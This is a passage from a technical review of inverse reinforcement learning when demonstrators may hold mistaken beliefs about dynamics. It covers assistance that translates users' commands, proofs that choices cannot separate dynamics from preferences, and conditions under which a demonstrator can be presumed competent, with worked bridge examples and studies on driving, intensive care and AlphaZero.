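Knowing a single task isn't enough either. The program could explain any move towards one target by supposing that the person expects to land directly on it, much like the wishful dynamics described earlier. This explanation fails with several targets, because the same button in the same place would have to lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the mistakes the program could attribute to the person. The person may be confused about which button does what, but the effect they expect from a button must be one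 that some button, or mixture of buttons, really has.

### Giving users the effect they expected

Once the system has estimated the person's beliefs, it can help with new tasks without knowing the goal. When the user gives a command a_user, the system predicts where the user expects to end up and substitutes the action that comes closest to producing that result:

a = argmin D( T_believed(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

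D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If a user presses "left" believing it will move them down, the system moves them down. This works only if some real action has roughly the effect the user expects. For example, if a driver thinks a heavy vehicle can stop instantly, no substitute action will make it do so.

Reddy and colleagues first tested this on a grid of 49 cells, with simulated users who were wrong about what their four buttons did. The estimates of the users' beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks rose. The beliefs were much easier to recover when users confused the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from place to place. The restriction on possible mistakes helped when the confusion was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied.

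In another test, a simulated user steered a point with arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user thought they controlled velocity and that the point had no inertia. The program correctly inferred both mistakes. The user circled the target or went out of bounds without help, but tended to go straight to it when the program translated the user's commands.

They also used the estimated beliefs to infer rewards. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning assumed that users understood their buttons, so it inferred the wrong goals. It recovered accurate rewards when given the estimated beliefs. A variant of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach, presumably because the two-step approach had already determined the users' beliefs from the known tasks. In all these tests, the simulated users acted near-optimally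 given their beliefs, as the method assumes.

### The lunar lander

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites gave nine known tasks. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

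The researchers represented the players' beliefs as a mixture of 100 random versions of the game's physics. Game speed mattered much more than the other settings. The players' choices made the most sense in a game slower than the real one, and they often crashed as if they had underestimated gravity.

Players succeeded significantly more often with assistance (F(1, 11) = 109.58) and crashed significantly less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

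| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| Rating: landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| Rating: avoided crashing | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| Rating: game carried out intended actions | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| Rating: understood the physics intuitively | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The assistance clearly helped, but its success is weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs the program attributed to them. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower game is easier for almost anyone. The study had no condition that slowed the game without using a model of the players' beliefs. Slow reactions could also make people fire the engine too late, even if they knew exactly how fast they were falling. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with.

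The system also didn't tailor its help to individuals. It assisted each player using a model fitted to the earlier players, and the model later fitted to that player's own rounds was the same. This suggests that all the players shared a difficulty, which could be a common misconception or the limits of human reaction time.

### From correcting commands to correcting beliefs

Reddy and colleagues assumed that a user's beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls confusing. But beginners' beliefs change as they learn, so a system that kept translating their commands according to their old beliefs would start to introduce errors. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* models this learning in people who control a cursor with body movements.

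Mistakes can also come from a false belief about the current situation rather than about how the world works. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who understand their environment but forget what they have seen. In its simulated maze, the user sees an object and must remember it to choose the matching exit. The observer knows the environment and the general form of the forgetting, and it estimates how quickly the user forgets from the user's actions. It found the correct rate in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant can then give a reminder to a user with mild memory loss and direct instructions to one with severe loss. These results come only from simulation, but they mean that a wrong turn isn't always evidence that the user misunderstands how the maze works.

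More recent work tries to correct the mistaken belief itself. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu et al., 2026) gives the example of a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. An assistant that only stops the cook prevents one accident, but the cook may later microwave a whole potato. Explaining that pressure builds up in sealed food prevents both accidents.

The SENSEI system starts with an expert's knowledge written as separate rules, including what each action requires and what it does. It compares the expert's plan with the student's, identifies the rules the student probably has wrong, and predicts the student's version of each. The researchers trained it on simulated students with one misconception each, but it could also separate several misconceptions in the same student. In a study with 20 people, it corrected 90% of their misconceptions.

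### Adopting a model or compensating for it

A learner trying to improve its own world model and an assistant trying to help a confused user can both start by inferring the subjective dynamics under which the demonstrator's choices make sense. They then use the result differently, depending on whether they presume the demonstrator's model or their own is correct.

Suppose again that a traveller with known tastes takes the detour on 88% of trips. The learner and the assistant both infer that the traveller believes the bridge fails 60% of the time. The learner adopts this figure and takes the detour too. The assistant keeps its view that the bridge is safe, and either explains this to the traveller or takes them across. If the learner is wrong to trust the traveller, it earns 4 points on the detour instead of 8 on the bridge. If the assistant is wrong to trust itself, the traveller gets an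 expected 2 points from a weak bridge instead of 4 from the detour.

The traveller's choices look the same in both cases, so the decision to adopt or compensate needs other support. The table lists the support that the main studies had.

| Study | Presumed right | Use of the estimated beliefs | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makino and Takeuchi, tiger problem | Demonstrator | Adopted | Researchers gave the simulated experts the true parameters |
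| Herman and colleagues, satellite map | Demonstrator | Adopted, together with observed moves | Researchers gave the simulated experts the true dynamics |
| Benac and colleagues, intensive care | Demonstrator | Adopted, as constraints on the learner's model | Outcomes of treatments clinicians gave, but almost none for those they avoided |
| Golub and colleagues, brain-machine interface | Observer | Used to explain errors | Researchers set the true mapping, and the monkey's model followed their changes to it |
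| Reddy and colleagues, lunar lander | Observer | Compensated for | Researchers had the game's physics, and players often crashed |
| Hiranaka and colleagues, planning tasks | Observer | Corrected | Expert's rules reliably solve the tasks |

Golub and colleagues suggested that running the cursor with the monkey's own model might improve control, but left this for later studies. They had the best evidence that a mistaken model caused the errors, because they could change the true dynamics and watch the monkey's model change in response. The lunar-lander study shows just as clearly that the players' actions were wrong for the real game, but it doesn't show whether mistaken beliefs were the reason.

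The intensive-care study had the least evidence about who was right. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* argues that the clinicians who produce such data can often be presumed near-optimal, or close to it. The hospital records could not confirm this general judgement for the treatments the clinicians avoided.

Assuming that the observer is right would have been even harder to justify with the hospital data. To call a clinician mistaken for avoiding a treatment, the observer has to know what the treatment would have done. Reddy and colleagues could find out what any action would do by running the game. But if clinicians never gave a treatment in some state, an observer of the hospital data would have only a uniform guess about its outcome, from smoothed counting. An assistant that treated this guess as the truth could "correct" clinicians who were right.

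## What the cases must assume to tell dynamics from preferences

The learner and the assistant in the last example could infer the traveller's beliefs because they already knew the traveller's tastes. Without that knowledge, the same choices would have fitted any belief about the bridge. A short proof shows that this is true of every softmax expert.

### Any dynamics can explain any choices

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability. Choose any dynamics T′ and any function V′ that assigns a number to each state. Neither has to resemble the real world. Now define the reward

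R′(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V′(s) − γ Σ T′(s′ | s, a) V′(s′)

A softmax expert with β = 1 who has this reward and believes in T′ will follow π exactly. To see why, first compute the action values. Adding the discounted value of the next state to R′ cancels its last term, which leaves

Q′(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V′(s)

The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q′) over all actions. Since the probabilities in π add up to one, this sum is exp(V′(s)), so V′ satisfies the equation for the state values. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V′ is the value function. The expert therefore chooses action a with probability exp(Q′(s, a) − V′(s)), which is π(a | s). For other values of β, the same proof works with log π divided by β.

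In the bridge example, suppose the expert takes the detour on 88% of trips, and let V′ be 10 at the goal, 0 after a failed crossing and 4.13 at the start. For any failure probability f, the formula then gives the detour a reward of −6 and the bridge a reward of 10f − 8. Experts with f = 0, 0.6 and 1 all make the same choices, but their preferences differ. At f = 0, the bridge's reward is −8, which is the 2-point penalty plus a 6-point dislike. At f = 0.6, it is −2, which is the penalty alone. At f = 1, it is +2, so the expert must enjoy stepping onto a bridge that always fails.

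If the reward is unrestricted, the expert's choices therefore support every T′ equally. A learner that maximises the full likelihood will then learn its dynamics only from observed outcomes, and will learn nothing about actions nobody has tried. Wei and colleagues proved this for changes in the dynamics that leave the value function unchanged. The formula above also allows V′ to change.

The learner has to find many more values than the expert's policy provides. In a gridworld with 25 tiles and four actions, like the one Benac and colleagues used, the policy consists of 75 independent probabilities, but the learner has to find 100 rewards and 2,400 independent transition probabilities.

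### The ambiguity that remains when the dynamics are known

The formula comes from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which uses the true dynamics in place of T′. The paper proves that each choice of V′ gives exactly one reward that explains the policy. Even a learner that knows the dynamics perfectly therefore has one free number per state, or 25 in the gridworld. The proof doesn't require the dynamics to be true, so it also applies to a learner with the wrong world model.

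Economists had found the same ambiguity earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that even if people's beliefs match the observed transition probabilities, researchers cannot recover people's utilities without fixing the discount factor, the distribution of momentary preferences, and the present and future utility of one reference action. They also cite a result by Manski that any model of forward-looking choice has an equivalent in which people ignore the future. Setting V′ to zero everywhere in the formula above produces this equivalent. The reward is then log π, which is higher for actions the expert takes more often.

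A standard remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state. In the bus-engine problem, for example, Kang explains that researchers specify in advance the payoff of replacing the engine. This is enough to recover all the other rewards if the dynamics are known, but not if the learner is also unsure of the dynamics. Fixing the detour's reward at −6 still leaves the bridge's at 10f − 8, so the learner can't work out the bridge's reward until it knows how often the bridge fails.

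### Simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why choosing the simplest explanation that fits fails for a related problem. Their observer knows the environment and a person's policy perfectly, but not the person's reward or how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

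An explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. In another, the person looks only one step ahead and gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes. In a third, the person looks one step ahead, has the opposite reward and always picks the worst action by that reward.

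An explanation in which the person wants the opposite and plans perversely is also about as long as the true one. In the bridge example, this person hates reaching the goal and is very bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's biases and desires is longer than the absurd explanations, so a preference for short programs would favour the absurd ones. They support this claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

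A mistaken belief about the bridge counts as part of the planner, so these results apply to deciding whether an expert has odd preferences or false beliefs. The argument also extends to a learner that doubts its own world model, because any record fits the short explanation that untried actions do nothing and the expert prefers what it habitually does.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that no amount of observed behaviour can establish. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The competence assumption is a normative assumption.

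### A second trip

Restricting the reward helps the learner tell dynamics from preferences. Suppose the expert's preferences stay the same between trips, and the learner sees the expert set out for a second goal worth only 3 points. The expert has to make the trip, and the penalties are unchanged.

If the bridge fails 60% of the time, crossing brings an expected 1.2 points and loses 2, so it is worth −0.8. The detour is worth 3 − 6 = −3, so the expert now crosses with probability 0.90. If the bridge is safe but the expert dislikes it by 6 points, crossing is worth 3 − 2 − 6 = −5, and the expert crosses with probability only 0.12.

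| Hypothesis | Probability after first trip | Probability of crossing on second trip | Posterior if expert crosses | Posterior if expert takes detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge safe, no special tastes | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Bridge fails 60% of the time | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Bridge safe, expert dislikes it by 6 points | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

The two explanations separate because a failed crossing loses the goal, so the danger matters less when the goal is worth less. The dislike takes off 6 points whatever lies on the other side. For a goal worth G points, a failure probability f and a dislike of d points, the log-odds of crossing are

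4 − Gf − d

On the first trip, every combination of failure chance f and dislike d with 10f + d = 6 fitted equally well. Trips to the second goal depend on 3f + d. If the learner sees many trips to each goal, it can subtract the log-odds of crossing for the first goal from those for the second, which cancels d and leaves 7f. If the expert crosses on 12% of trips to the first goal and 90% of trips to the second, the log-odds are −2 and 2.2, so 7f = 4.2 and f = 0.6. Since 10f + d = 6, d is zero. An expert with a 30% chance of failure and a 3-point dislike would also cross on 12% of trips to the first goal, but on only about 52% of trips to the second.

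The learner needs both trips. If it had observed only the second, in which the expert took the route it predicted, its probability that the bridge is weak would have stayed at about 0.05.

These posteriors use only the expert's choice, but the learner may also see whether the bridge holds. If it holds, the probability that it is weak falls from 0.65 to 0.43, because a weak bridge would hold only 40% of the time. If it fails, it must be weak, since the other two hypotheses rule out failure.

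The second trip doesn't help the learner tell a weak bridge from an expert who wrongly thinks the bridge is weak, because that expert also crosses with probability 0.90. If the learner includes this hypothesis with the same prior as before, a weak bridge and a mistaken expert each have probability 0.40 after the second choice.

### Which changes are informative

Raising the goal's value to 20 points would have helped much less. An expert facing a weak bridge would then take the detour almost every time, but one who dislikes bridges would still take it 88% of the time. Seeing the detour again would therefore raise the odds that the bridge is weak, rather than that the expert dislikes bridges, by only 14%.

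Changing the detour's penalty would show what β is, but it wouldn't separate the two, because it moves the log-odds by the same amount under both. If raising the penalty from 6 points to 8 moves the log-odds of crossing from −2 to 0, each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so β is 1. A learner that doesn't know β, f or d can therefore find all three by varying the detour's penalty and the goal's value separately.

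Repairing the bridge would also work, provided both the expert and the learner know about the repair. An expert who had feared a failure would now cross with probability 0.98, and one who dislikes bridges would still cross with probability 0.12.

All these comparisons assume that the expert's taste stays constant. If the expert gets more nervous when more is at stake, so that their dislike of the bridge is always 0.6 times the value of the goal, that dislike takes off 6 points on the first trip and 1.8 on the second. A bridge that fails 60% of the time takes off the same amounts, so no set of goals could separate the two explanations. If the reward can change freely between trips, the proof applies to each trip separately.

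The method extends to larger problems. Suppose the learner knows the reward for each goal, and has seen one common action often enough in every state to know where it leads. It can use that action to work out V, by the same steps that Kang uses for an action with a known reward. For any other action b, the softmax formula then gives

Σ T(s′ | s, b) V(s′) = [log π(b | s) + V(s) − R(s, b)] / γ

The learner knows everything on the right side of the equation, so the expert's choices give it the average value of the states that b leads to. In a world with n states, that is one equation for n − 1 unknown probabilities. Each further goal changes V and adds an equation, so n − 1 sufficiently different goals would determine these probabilities. An unknown but constant dislike of b adds one unknown and requires one more goal. The bridge has two outcomes and therefore one unknown probability, so two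 goals were enough to find both the failure rate and the dislike.

In some problems the stakes vary even though the goal stays the same. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by An, Hu and Xiao on inferring people's beliefs without assuming those beliefs are accurate. For tasks with a fixed end, they mainly assume that payoffs and transition probabilities don't change over time. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices depend only on immediate rewards. One period earlier, choices also depend on where the person thinks each action leads. For tasks with no fixed end, An, Hu and Xiao need the stronger assumption that people have accurate beliefs about one of the state variables.

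### Several experts and chosen environments

A larger literature studies the opposite problem, in which the dynamics vary in a known way and the reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors determine that reward up to a constant. Each expert's policy alone determines the reward except for one free number per state. Both sets of numbers must produce the same reward, which usually leaves only the constant undetermined.

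In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test that a program can run. They stack the two environments' transition matrices into one matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. To pass, the rank must be 2n − 1 for n states, which is 49 in a world with 25 tiles.

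If some variable, such as the weather or a stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, a driver's choice of route can't reveal a love of sunshine, because it doesn't affect the weather.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments for demonstrations. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects those where new demonstrations would add the most information. In their experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

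A learner whose world model may be wrong can still use the papers' general strategy of choosing conditions under which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. The guarantees no longer apply, because all three papers use the dynamics to calculate what each demonstration reveals. If the dynamics are unknown and differ between environments, every new environment in the 25-tile world adds 75 choice probabilities and another 2,400 unknown transition probabilities, so collecting more experts makes the problem larger. To learn about dynamics from choices, the learner needs the dynamics to stay the same while the goals change in known ways.

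Estimated dynamics are also risky to use in the rank test. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change a matrix's rank, so a learner with a slightly wrong world model could conclude that it has enough information when it doesn't. Similarly, Cao and colleagues note that two environments may be different enough in theory but so similar that small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

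Rolland and colleagues show that a reward built from a few known features is easier to identify, and this result does carry over. In the satellite experiment, Herman and colleagues simplified both the reward and the dynamics, leaving 38 independent unknowns, compared with 1,600 independent choice probabilities in the expert's policy. A unique answer is impossible with far fewer probabilities than unknowns, and it isn't guaranteed even with more.

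### The restrictions in the seven cases

Each of the seven cases avoids the non-identifiability result by restricting the reward, the dynamics or both.

| Case | Taken as known | Inferred | Restriction that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makino and Takeuchi, tiger problem | Prize, listening penalty, discount factor, β | Tiger's position, reliability of hearing, penalty for meeting the tiger | Only four unknown numbers, and the growls depend on three of them but not on the penalty |
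| Herman and colleagues, satellite map | Terrain of each cell, reward features, discount factor | Two reward weights and the dynamics | No reward feature for forest, and the same dynamics in all cells of one terrain |
| Benac and colleagues, intensive care | Reward, discount factor, ε | Dynamics | Known reward, so an avoided treatment must have worse results |
| Wei and colleagues, offline learning | Discount factor, β, weight λ on accuracy | Reward and the expert's believed dynamics | Beliefs must predict observed outcomes; for untried actions, only the limits on the reward |
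| Richens and colleagues, general agents | Every goal, and a limit on the agent's failure rate | Dynamics | Many goals that the learner sets itself |
| Goodman and colleagues, causal learning | Size of the reward, penalty per action, strength of causes | Causal structure and which events the demonstrator wants | Every action has the same penalty, so nobody acts for the sake of the action |
| Reddy and colleagues, lunar lander | True dynamics, rewards of the training tasks, β | The user's believed dynamics | Several known tasks, and limits on the possible mistakes |

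The restrictions in the intensive-care, general-agent and lunar-lander work exclude unknown preferences. If the expert does have such preferences, the learner's answer will be confidently wrong instead of ambiguous. Suppose the bridge is safe, but the expert dislikes it by 6 points and takes the detour. ITL with ε set to 2 would require the bridge to be worth at least 2 points less than the detour, and so estimate that the bridge fails at least 60% of the time.

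Goodman and colleagues infer what the demonstrator wants, but their model can only choose from a list of events. If a child taps a box because tapping is part of the game, like the children Keupp and colleagues studied, the model can't represent that reason and would have to treat the tap as a probable cause.

The tiger and satellite experiments come closest to separating preferences from dynamics because the researchers knew which few numbers were missing. Wei and colleagues' method allows the most flexible reward and depends most on observed outcomes.

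Some of these restrictions can be tested, because a restricted reward may fail to fit the observed policy, while an unrestricted reward fits any policy. Magnac and Thesmar point out that researchers can test their restrictions when they impose more of them than they need. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes such a test for competing firms. The test relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects one part of the model but not another. Researchers used it to check whether firms' beliefs were accurate and found significant evidence that Burger King's were biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs would have led them to underestimate the effect of competition. To recover both the beliefs and the payoffs, however, they also needed reliable estimates of the beliefs at two values of that variable.

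The bridge allows a similar test. If β is 1, f is 0.6 and there is no dislike, the expert should cross on 60% of trips to a goal worth 6 points. A crossing rate of only 20% would mean that something in the model was wrong, such as the constant taste or the softmax rule. But a rate of 60% wouldn't prove that the bridge is weak, because an expert whose dislike grows in proportion to the stakes would also cross at that rate, and so would one who is mistaken about the bridge.

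## When it is reasonable to assume the demonstrator is competent

A demonstrator's choices alone can't justify assuming that they are competent, so the learner needs other evidence, such as what the demonstrator could see or how well their earlier decisions turned out.

### Four premises

Assuming that the demonstrator is competent means assuming that they have accurate beliefs about the dynamics and plan well. To use a demonstrator's choice to correct its world model, the learner must also know what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. The demonstrator's options and their drawbacks must match those the learner will face.

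In the table below, the bridge is safe for the learner, but the traveller still takes the detour on 88% of trips. Each row breaks only one of the four premises.

| Premise that fails | Why the traveller takes the detour | Bridge, as the traveller values it | Detour, as the traveller values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Wrongly thinks the bridge fails 60% of the time | 2 | 4 |
| Good planning | Forgets the detour's 6-point penalty | 8 | 10 |
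| Known aim | Has an errand along the detour worth 6 points | 8 | 10 |
| Same options and costs | Drives a lorry, and the bridge fails under lorries 60% of the time | 2 | 4 |

If a learner on a bicycle took the detour as a sign of danger, it would misjudge its own crossing in all four cases. Even if each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 66% chance that all four are true. To be 90% sure of all four, the learner would have to be about 97% sure of each.

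Whether a demonstrator's beliefs are accurate depends on how the demonstrator could have formed them. People learn what an action does mostly by taking it and seeing the result. A traveller who has avoided a bridge for years has no more recent experience of it than the learner. The assumption of competence is therefore weakest for avoided actions, where the learner has most to gain from it. The traveller's belief would need another source, such as an engineer's report. For clinicians, that source might be their training or trials on other patients.

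It is easier to assume that a demonstrator plans well when the task needs little foresight, such as braking for a pedestrian, which takes one step. Choosing treatments over several days takes many steps, and a clinician who knows what each drug does could still choose a poor sequence.

Benac and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume a known aim in medicine because clinicians can say which outcomes are good, such as stable blood pressure, whereas the body's response to treatment is hard to predict even with specialist knowledge. They accept that rewards are harder to specify in fields such as robotics. But clinicians who agree on which outcomes are good may still disagree about how to trade one against another, and the intensive-care reward gave a one-step decline in oxygenation the same weight as a one-step decline in kidney function.

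A robot can share the demonstrator's dynamics if the person teaches it by moving its arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this arrangement. Their objectives can still differ, because a person pushing a robot's arm also wants to save effort. Similarly, a clinician may avoid a treatment because the ward has too few nurses to monitor it. A learner advising a better-staffed hospital would be wrong to conclude that the treatment works badly.

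### A better view of the road

A learner has reason to trust a demonstrator's beliefs when the demonstrator can see something the learner can't. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) considers a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk while a human-driven car ahead in the next lane blocks its view. If the human driver brakes, someone may be crossing.

The self-driving car divides the hidden area into cells and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each cell is occupied:

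P(occupied | sensors, driver's action) ∝ P(driver's action | occupied) × P(occupied | sensors)

The driver's braking is evidence in the same way as the traveller's detour, though it corrects the car's picture of the current state rather than its model of the dynamics. Afolabi and colleagues estimated the driver's behaviour from recorded drives instead of deriving it from a softmax rule, so the car relies on how drivers actually behave near pedestrians, including any drivers who react late. Where such recordings exist, a learner can measure the demonstrator's competence rather than assume it.

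Five people drove in a simulator for about an hour each, which produced 1,440 approaches to a crosswalk. In half of them, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop and crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow down or stood still. Maps of the hidden area that used the drivers' actions had an average error of 0.169, compared with 1.085 for a standard method that ignores other drivers. The difference had nearly disappeared by the end of each approach, when the errors were 0.289 and 0.377. Because the same five people supplied the data for building and testing the model, these results don't show how well it would interpret other people's driving.

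The researchers also used 346 video clips of real crosswalks. Before accounting for the driver's action, the model assigned the pedestrian's true position a probability of 0.064.

| Driver's action | Probability of the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Decelerating | 0.080 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the pedestrian's true position four times as probable, while a fast one made it about one-thirtieth as probable. Afolabi and colleagues explain that the data contained few cars moving at a constant speed and little detail about the context. They describe the method as most informative in safety-critical situations. But a driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian also keeps moving, and a car programmed to trust this driver would look for the pedestrian in the wrong place.

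*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related ambiguity. A driver who keeps a steady speed may be on an open road or in moving traffic, so the model produces several possible scenes for the same behaviour. It also combines evidence from several drivers. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) applies the idea to robots in crowds, where a person who slows down or takes a detour may be avoiding someone the robot can't see.

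How much evidence a learner needs before assuming a demonstrator is competent depends on what it will do with the conclusion it draws. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes two scenarios at a junction where a building hides part of the main road. In one, another driver slows almost to a stop, and the waiting car infers that a hidden vehicle is coming and gives way. If it is wrong, it loses a few seconds. In the other, a driver on the main road stops for a long time without seeming to want to turn. The waiting car infers that the only rational explanation is a hidden vehicle blocking the way, so it turns left through the gap. If the driver has only stopped to answer a phone, the waiting car has pulled out in front of someone who may set off at any moment.

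### A record of good results

In chess, a demonstrator sees the same board as the learner. The reason to trust AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is that it plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether some of the world's best players could learn from it.

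The grandmasters already knew the rules, so they had nothing to learn about the dynamics of the board. They could improve only their judgement of how good a position is, which corresponds to V in the equation for action values.

The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

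Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per pattern, with a standard error of 0.12. If each pattern counts as one observation, however, the standard error must be at least 0.32 given those changes. The gain is still more than twice that minimum, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

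The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers taught weaker versions of AlphaZero, they compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did not run this comparison with the grandmasters.

The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so its results show that the grandmasters came to choose AlphaZero's moves more often. AlphaZero's record is the reason to call this an improvement.

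That record doesn't guarantee that AlphaZero's best move is also best for a human. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. Later in its line, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved; otherwise White would be lost. A move's value depends on playing well afterwards, so a player who copies the start of such a plan without seeing the rest may do worse than with the natural move. In terms of the four premises, the human and AlphaZero don't have the same options.

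A learner can also trust a choice without understanding the reason for it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. A learner that explained this network's moves in human terms could easily pick the wrong explanation, even if the moves were excellent.

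### Signs missing from the record

The self-driving car can learn from a driver with a better view because its model includes the possibility of a hidden pedestrian. If a learner's model has no variable for what the expert saw, the learner can draw the wrong conclusions from actions based on that extra knowledge.

The intensive-care records described each patient by four measurements, but a clinician at the bedside sees much more. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state have a failing heart, which shows up on an ultrasound scan that the record leaves out. Fluid helps 70% of the patients with a healthy heart and 20% of those with a failing one, while a vasopressor helps 50% of both groups. Clinicians give fluid to the patients with a healthy heart and the vasopressor to the rest, so 60% of patients improve.

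The learner sees only that fluid worked 70% of the time and the vasopressor 50%. If it recommends fluid for every patient, 45% will improve. The clinicians' beliefs, plans and aims were all sound, and more records of the same four measurements would not reveal the mistake.

The clinicians' choices can also mislead the learner. Suppose almost everyone in this hospital with high creatinine has a failing heart, so clinicians avoid giving these patients fluid. A method such as ITL would wrongly infer that fluid works badly because of the high creatinine, when the danger comes from the failing heart. In a hospital where high creatinine usually results from dehydration, the learner would then recommend against the fluid those patients need.

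### Experts who copied one another

Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they judged independently. Suppose the bridge is either safe or fails 60% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. Each traveller gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see which routes earlier travellers took but not the hints they got. Everyone takes the route with the higher expected value.

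If the first traveller hears that the bridge is weak, crossing is worth 3.8 points and the detour 4, so they take the detour. If the second hears the same, they take it too. A third traveller who hears that the bridge is safe then has two hints that it is weak and one that it is safe. Crossing is again worth only 3.8, so the third also takes the detour. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, and their private hints no longer affect what they do. Economists call this an information cascade.

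A learner that treated ten detours as independent hints would put the odds of a weak bridge at about 4,800 to 1. But the detours contain only two independent hints, which make the odds 5.4 to 1. If the bridge is safe, there is a 9% chance that the first two hints are both wrong, in which case nobody ever crosses. Because nobody tests the bridge during a cascade of detours, no outcome can correct it, whereas a cascade of crossings would end when the bridge first failed.

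When clinicians follow a shared protocol, thousands of identical decisions may represent the judgement of the few people who wrote it. Habits can also spread without anyone judging whether they are useful, as over-imitation in children suggests.

A driver may brake only because the car in front did. *Don't double it* (2026) notes that the model by Itkina and colleagues bases each prediction on one road user and ignores interactions between road users. If three drivers brake in a chain, combining their actions could count one sighting of a pedestrian three times. The most informative actions are those that don't depend on other people's, such as the first driver's braking or the decisions of clinicians at hospitals that had no contact with one another.

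### Experts who attend to some things and not others

An expert who is careful about one consequence of an action can be careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

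Their model replaces the single β with a separate βᵢ for each feature i:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

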